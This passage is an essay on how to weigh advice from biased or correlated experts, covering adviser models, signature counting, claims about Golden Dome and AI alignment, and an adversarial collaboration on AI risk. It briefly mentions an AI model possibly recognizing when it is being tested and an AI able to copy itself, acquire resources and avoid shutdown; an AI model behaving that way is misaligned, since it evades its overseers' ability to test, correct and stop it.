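Calvert found that a rational leader may seek out advisers who share the leader's leanings, even if they cost as much as neutral ones. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and illustrated it with three historical decisions. Three chosen cases can't show how often like-minded advisers warn against what a leader favors, and a warning is useful only if it reaches the person deciding. Woodruff's doubts were the kind Calvert had in mind, but his director stopped the letters that contained them.

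Voters seem to reason in roughly this way about newspapers. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements of the Democratic candidate moved fewer voters when they came from left-leaning papers than from neutral or right-leaning ones, and the reverse held for Republicans. When George W. Bush ran against Al Gore, the Dallas Morning News endorsed Bush and persuaded less than 1 percent of its readers to switch. The Chicago Sun-Times also endorsed Bush, although the researchers had given it a 58 percent chance of endorsing Gore, and about 3 percent of its readers switched, according to *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011). Those odds make the Sun-Times nearly neutral, so this is better evidence that readers discount endorsements from loyal papers than that they give extra weight to endorsements that go against a paper's leaning.

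A government can also consult two interested experts at once. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the 1982 theory to two advisers who know the same facts. A second adviser biased in the same direction adds nothing. One biased in the opposite direction helps, because each limits how far the other can mislead. But if both are extremists, neither reveals anything, and the benefit also disappears if an extremist speaks last. By this theory, a legislator may learn nothing from a balanced hearing with one fierce supporter and one fierce critic.

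Advisers in these models can only make assertions, but real experts can show evidence. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advice that a listener can verify. They found that a shrewd, well-informed decision maker who knows what the parties want may not need them to compete, but that competition is generally not enough to bring out all the relevant information for an uninformed one. One condition for full disclosure, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize it, is that whatever the truth is, some party who can reveal it wants it known. The dispute over laser satellites came close to meeting this condition, because both sides could check the published calculations for mistakes. The dispute over the X-ray laser did not, because the outsiders who would gladly have published bad results had no access to them.

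Migrow, Park and Squintani's theoretical paper *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2025) compares a loyal adviser who knows less with a more biased one who knows more. It finds that a leader may do best to exclude the loyal adviser, because the better-informed one will then be more truthful. If the informed adviser is biased enough, however, the leader should replace that adviser instead.

### Counting signatures

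Public letters on disputed technologies often carry hundreds of names, but signers who studied under the same teachers, read the same reports and support the same policy are likely to make the same mistakes. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. If ten committed opponents each had the table's ratio of about 1.6 and their opinions were independent, together they would turn even odds into about 99 to 1.

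A simple formula gives the effect of this overlap. If the errors in *n* estimates all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, ten opinions are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 100 to 4.8 and 500 to just under five, and no number of further signatures would bring the total above five. Five independent opponents would raise even odds to about 10 to 1, which is useful evidence but far less than a reader might expect from 500 names. The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no opinions.

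Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the general limits on what dependent sources can add. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, called it surprising that an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little. Measured correlations between experts' judgments can be much higher than 0.2. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modeling. These figures overstate the problem because they include cases where doctors agree because they are all right, and only shared errors make the extra opinions redundant.

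An expert who reached the same conclusion from different evidence, or despite a different interest, adds more support than another signature on a joint statement. For example, the few advisers who told President Johnson that Nike-X would not stop a Soviet attack had served presidents of both parties. The AI employees who signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI development had something to lose, but they work in one industry and read much of the same research.

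A letter also leaves out everyone who read it and declined to sign, so readers can't tell whether 500 signatures came from 600 people asked or from 20,000.

### Five questions to ask of any claim

A reader can't use a likelihood ratio without knowing exactly what the expert has claimed. Five questions usually make the claim clear: which task, which opponent, which designs, whose data, and by what date. The table applies them to one pessimistic and one optimistic claim from the current disputes.

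| Question | Lamb and Grego, October 2026: Golden Dome is infeasible | Leike, January 2026: alignment increasingly looks solvable |
|---|---|---|
| Which task? | Stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack, and also several smaller ones | Aligning an AI researcher of about human ability, which would then align its successors |
| Which opponent? | Countries able to fire many missiles together, shorten their burn and release decoys | Possibly the model itself, if it can recognize a test |
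| Which designs? | Today's interceptors and publicly known kinds of orbital interceptor | Language models that first learn from human writing |
| Whose data? | Public test records and physicists' own calculations | Mostly Anthropic's audits of its own models |
| By what date? | "The foreseeable future" | None |

Hardly anyone disputes the part of the Golden Dome claim about a major attack, but the rest depends on a secret design. The critics' arguments about launch timing and decoys still apply to anything the Pentagon builds, though their cost estimates may not. On alignment, an Anthropic research leader would probably report progress whether the problem was nearly solved or only looked that way in tests, so Leike's opinion alone is modest evidence. His test results deserve more weight, to the extent that outsiders such as METR can examine them. Neither claim has a date, so nobody can score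 either one as it stands.

### What institutions can do

A government, unlike a reader, can arrange to get better advice as well as discount biased statements. The simplest step is to make experts declare their interests. *Biased advice*, a study of how lay people use conflicted advisers, found that such disclosures often did harm when the advice was sound, presumably because people discounted it anyway. Access to an unbiased adviser improved people's decisions most, but they were poor judges of when they needed one. This supports making independent review compulsory, although ministers and generals may not behave like the lay people in the study. Independent review also requires unbiased reviewers, and Paul Doty doubted that any existed in the case of Safeguard.

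There is less evidence for staged funding, one of Lin's recommendations. No source compares similar weapons programs with and without strict stopping points. The expert systems in DARPA's Strategic Computing Program failed despite the milestones that Congress imposed. Milestones work best when they measure the thing most likely to fail, which in that program was writing the rules.

Scored forecasts have better support, but they don't clearly identify whom to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18, too little to distinguish from chance. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A government would therefore have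 gained more accuracy by combining the experts' forecasts than by picking the best group, though extending the current trend did as well as the combined forecast.

The most ambitious remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which opposing experts together design a study or forecasting exercise that both sides accept as fair. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About a third said somebody's beliefs had shifted, a quarter said nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favored the other side. Most rated the work better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

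These figures are biased in the method's favor because no scholar whose project collapsed replied to the survey, and the survey's writers favor the method. The way the projects ran may be more useful than the figures. Each side had to justify its choices before seeing the data, and one participant discovered that an analytical decision their own team had made explained part of the conflict with a rival theory. Missile testing has lacked this advance justification. If the Pentagon and its critics agreed beforehand which decoys a fair test should include, neither side could easily redefine success after seeing the result.

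### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question that nobody can settle by experiment. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In the spring of 2023, it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, and had them read, forecast and argue for eight weeks. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation paying for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

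The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public beginning to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Ignorance does not explain the remaining gap, because the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

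The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups mostly needed different evidence. Skeptics wanted to see real systems seeking power or helping to create lethal technologies, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment research.

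The two groups disagreed less on other questions. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Asked about severe harm within a thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the skeptics gave a median of 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. A minister who had heard only "0.12 percent" and "20 percent" would not have known how close the groups were on these questions.

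One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the skeptics' refusal to change their forecasts counted heavily against the worried group. The reader argued that superforecasters would have lost little by raising their risk estimates to 2 or 3 percent, whereas people who work on AI safety want their work to matter. The difference in motives is real, but superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters with no stake in the answer can still make the same mistake if they all expect the world to change slowly.

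The trial produced a list of dated questions, most of which will be settled in 2030, and a record of what each side said would change its mind. Few weapons disputes have produced either. The trial did not show that opponents will agree if they talk for long enough.

### When the arithmetic misleads

All the probabilities in the likelihood table are guesses, and the conclusions depend on them. If the committed opponent would call a workable weapon infeasible only 30 percent of the time, the opponent's verdict would raise the probability that the weapon is infeasible from 50 to 76 percent. If the opponent would do so 90 percent of the time, it would rise only to 51 percent. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool when ignorance is the main problem. For example, if one side of a die certainly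 has a star and three more might, the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Likewise, a range of 51 to 76 percent is a more honest estimate after the opponent's verdict than 61 percent.

Interests are also easy to disguise. The sponsor's admission earned a ratio of 20 because a sponsor would almost never make it falsely. But an admission may bring the sponsor a reputation for candor, or lead to rules that hurt a rival, as Sacks suspected of Amodei's warnings about AI. If sponsors would call a workable technology infeasible 10 percent of the time for such reasons, the ratio falls to 4, the same as for the disinterested expert. Once sponsors learn that listeners reward admissions, they also have a reason to admit small faults so that people will believe them about large ones.

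A greater danger is that readers will discount the speaker instead of checking the argument. The ratio measures how much weight to give an expert's word alone. If others can check a calculation and find it correct, the motives of the person who produced it no longer matter. Bethe judged the theory of muffled nuclear tests on its calculations, although Teller had encouraged it. A reader who dismissed Jastrow because he supported Star Wars would have kept believing the mistaken claim that the accelerator would weigh 40,000 tons. Knowing an expert's stake is most useful for deciding which assumptions to check first, namely those that help the expert's side.
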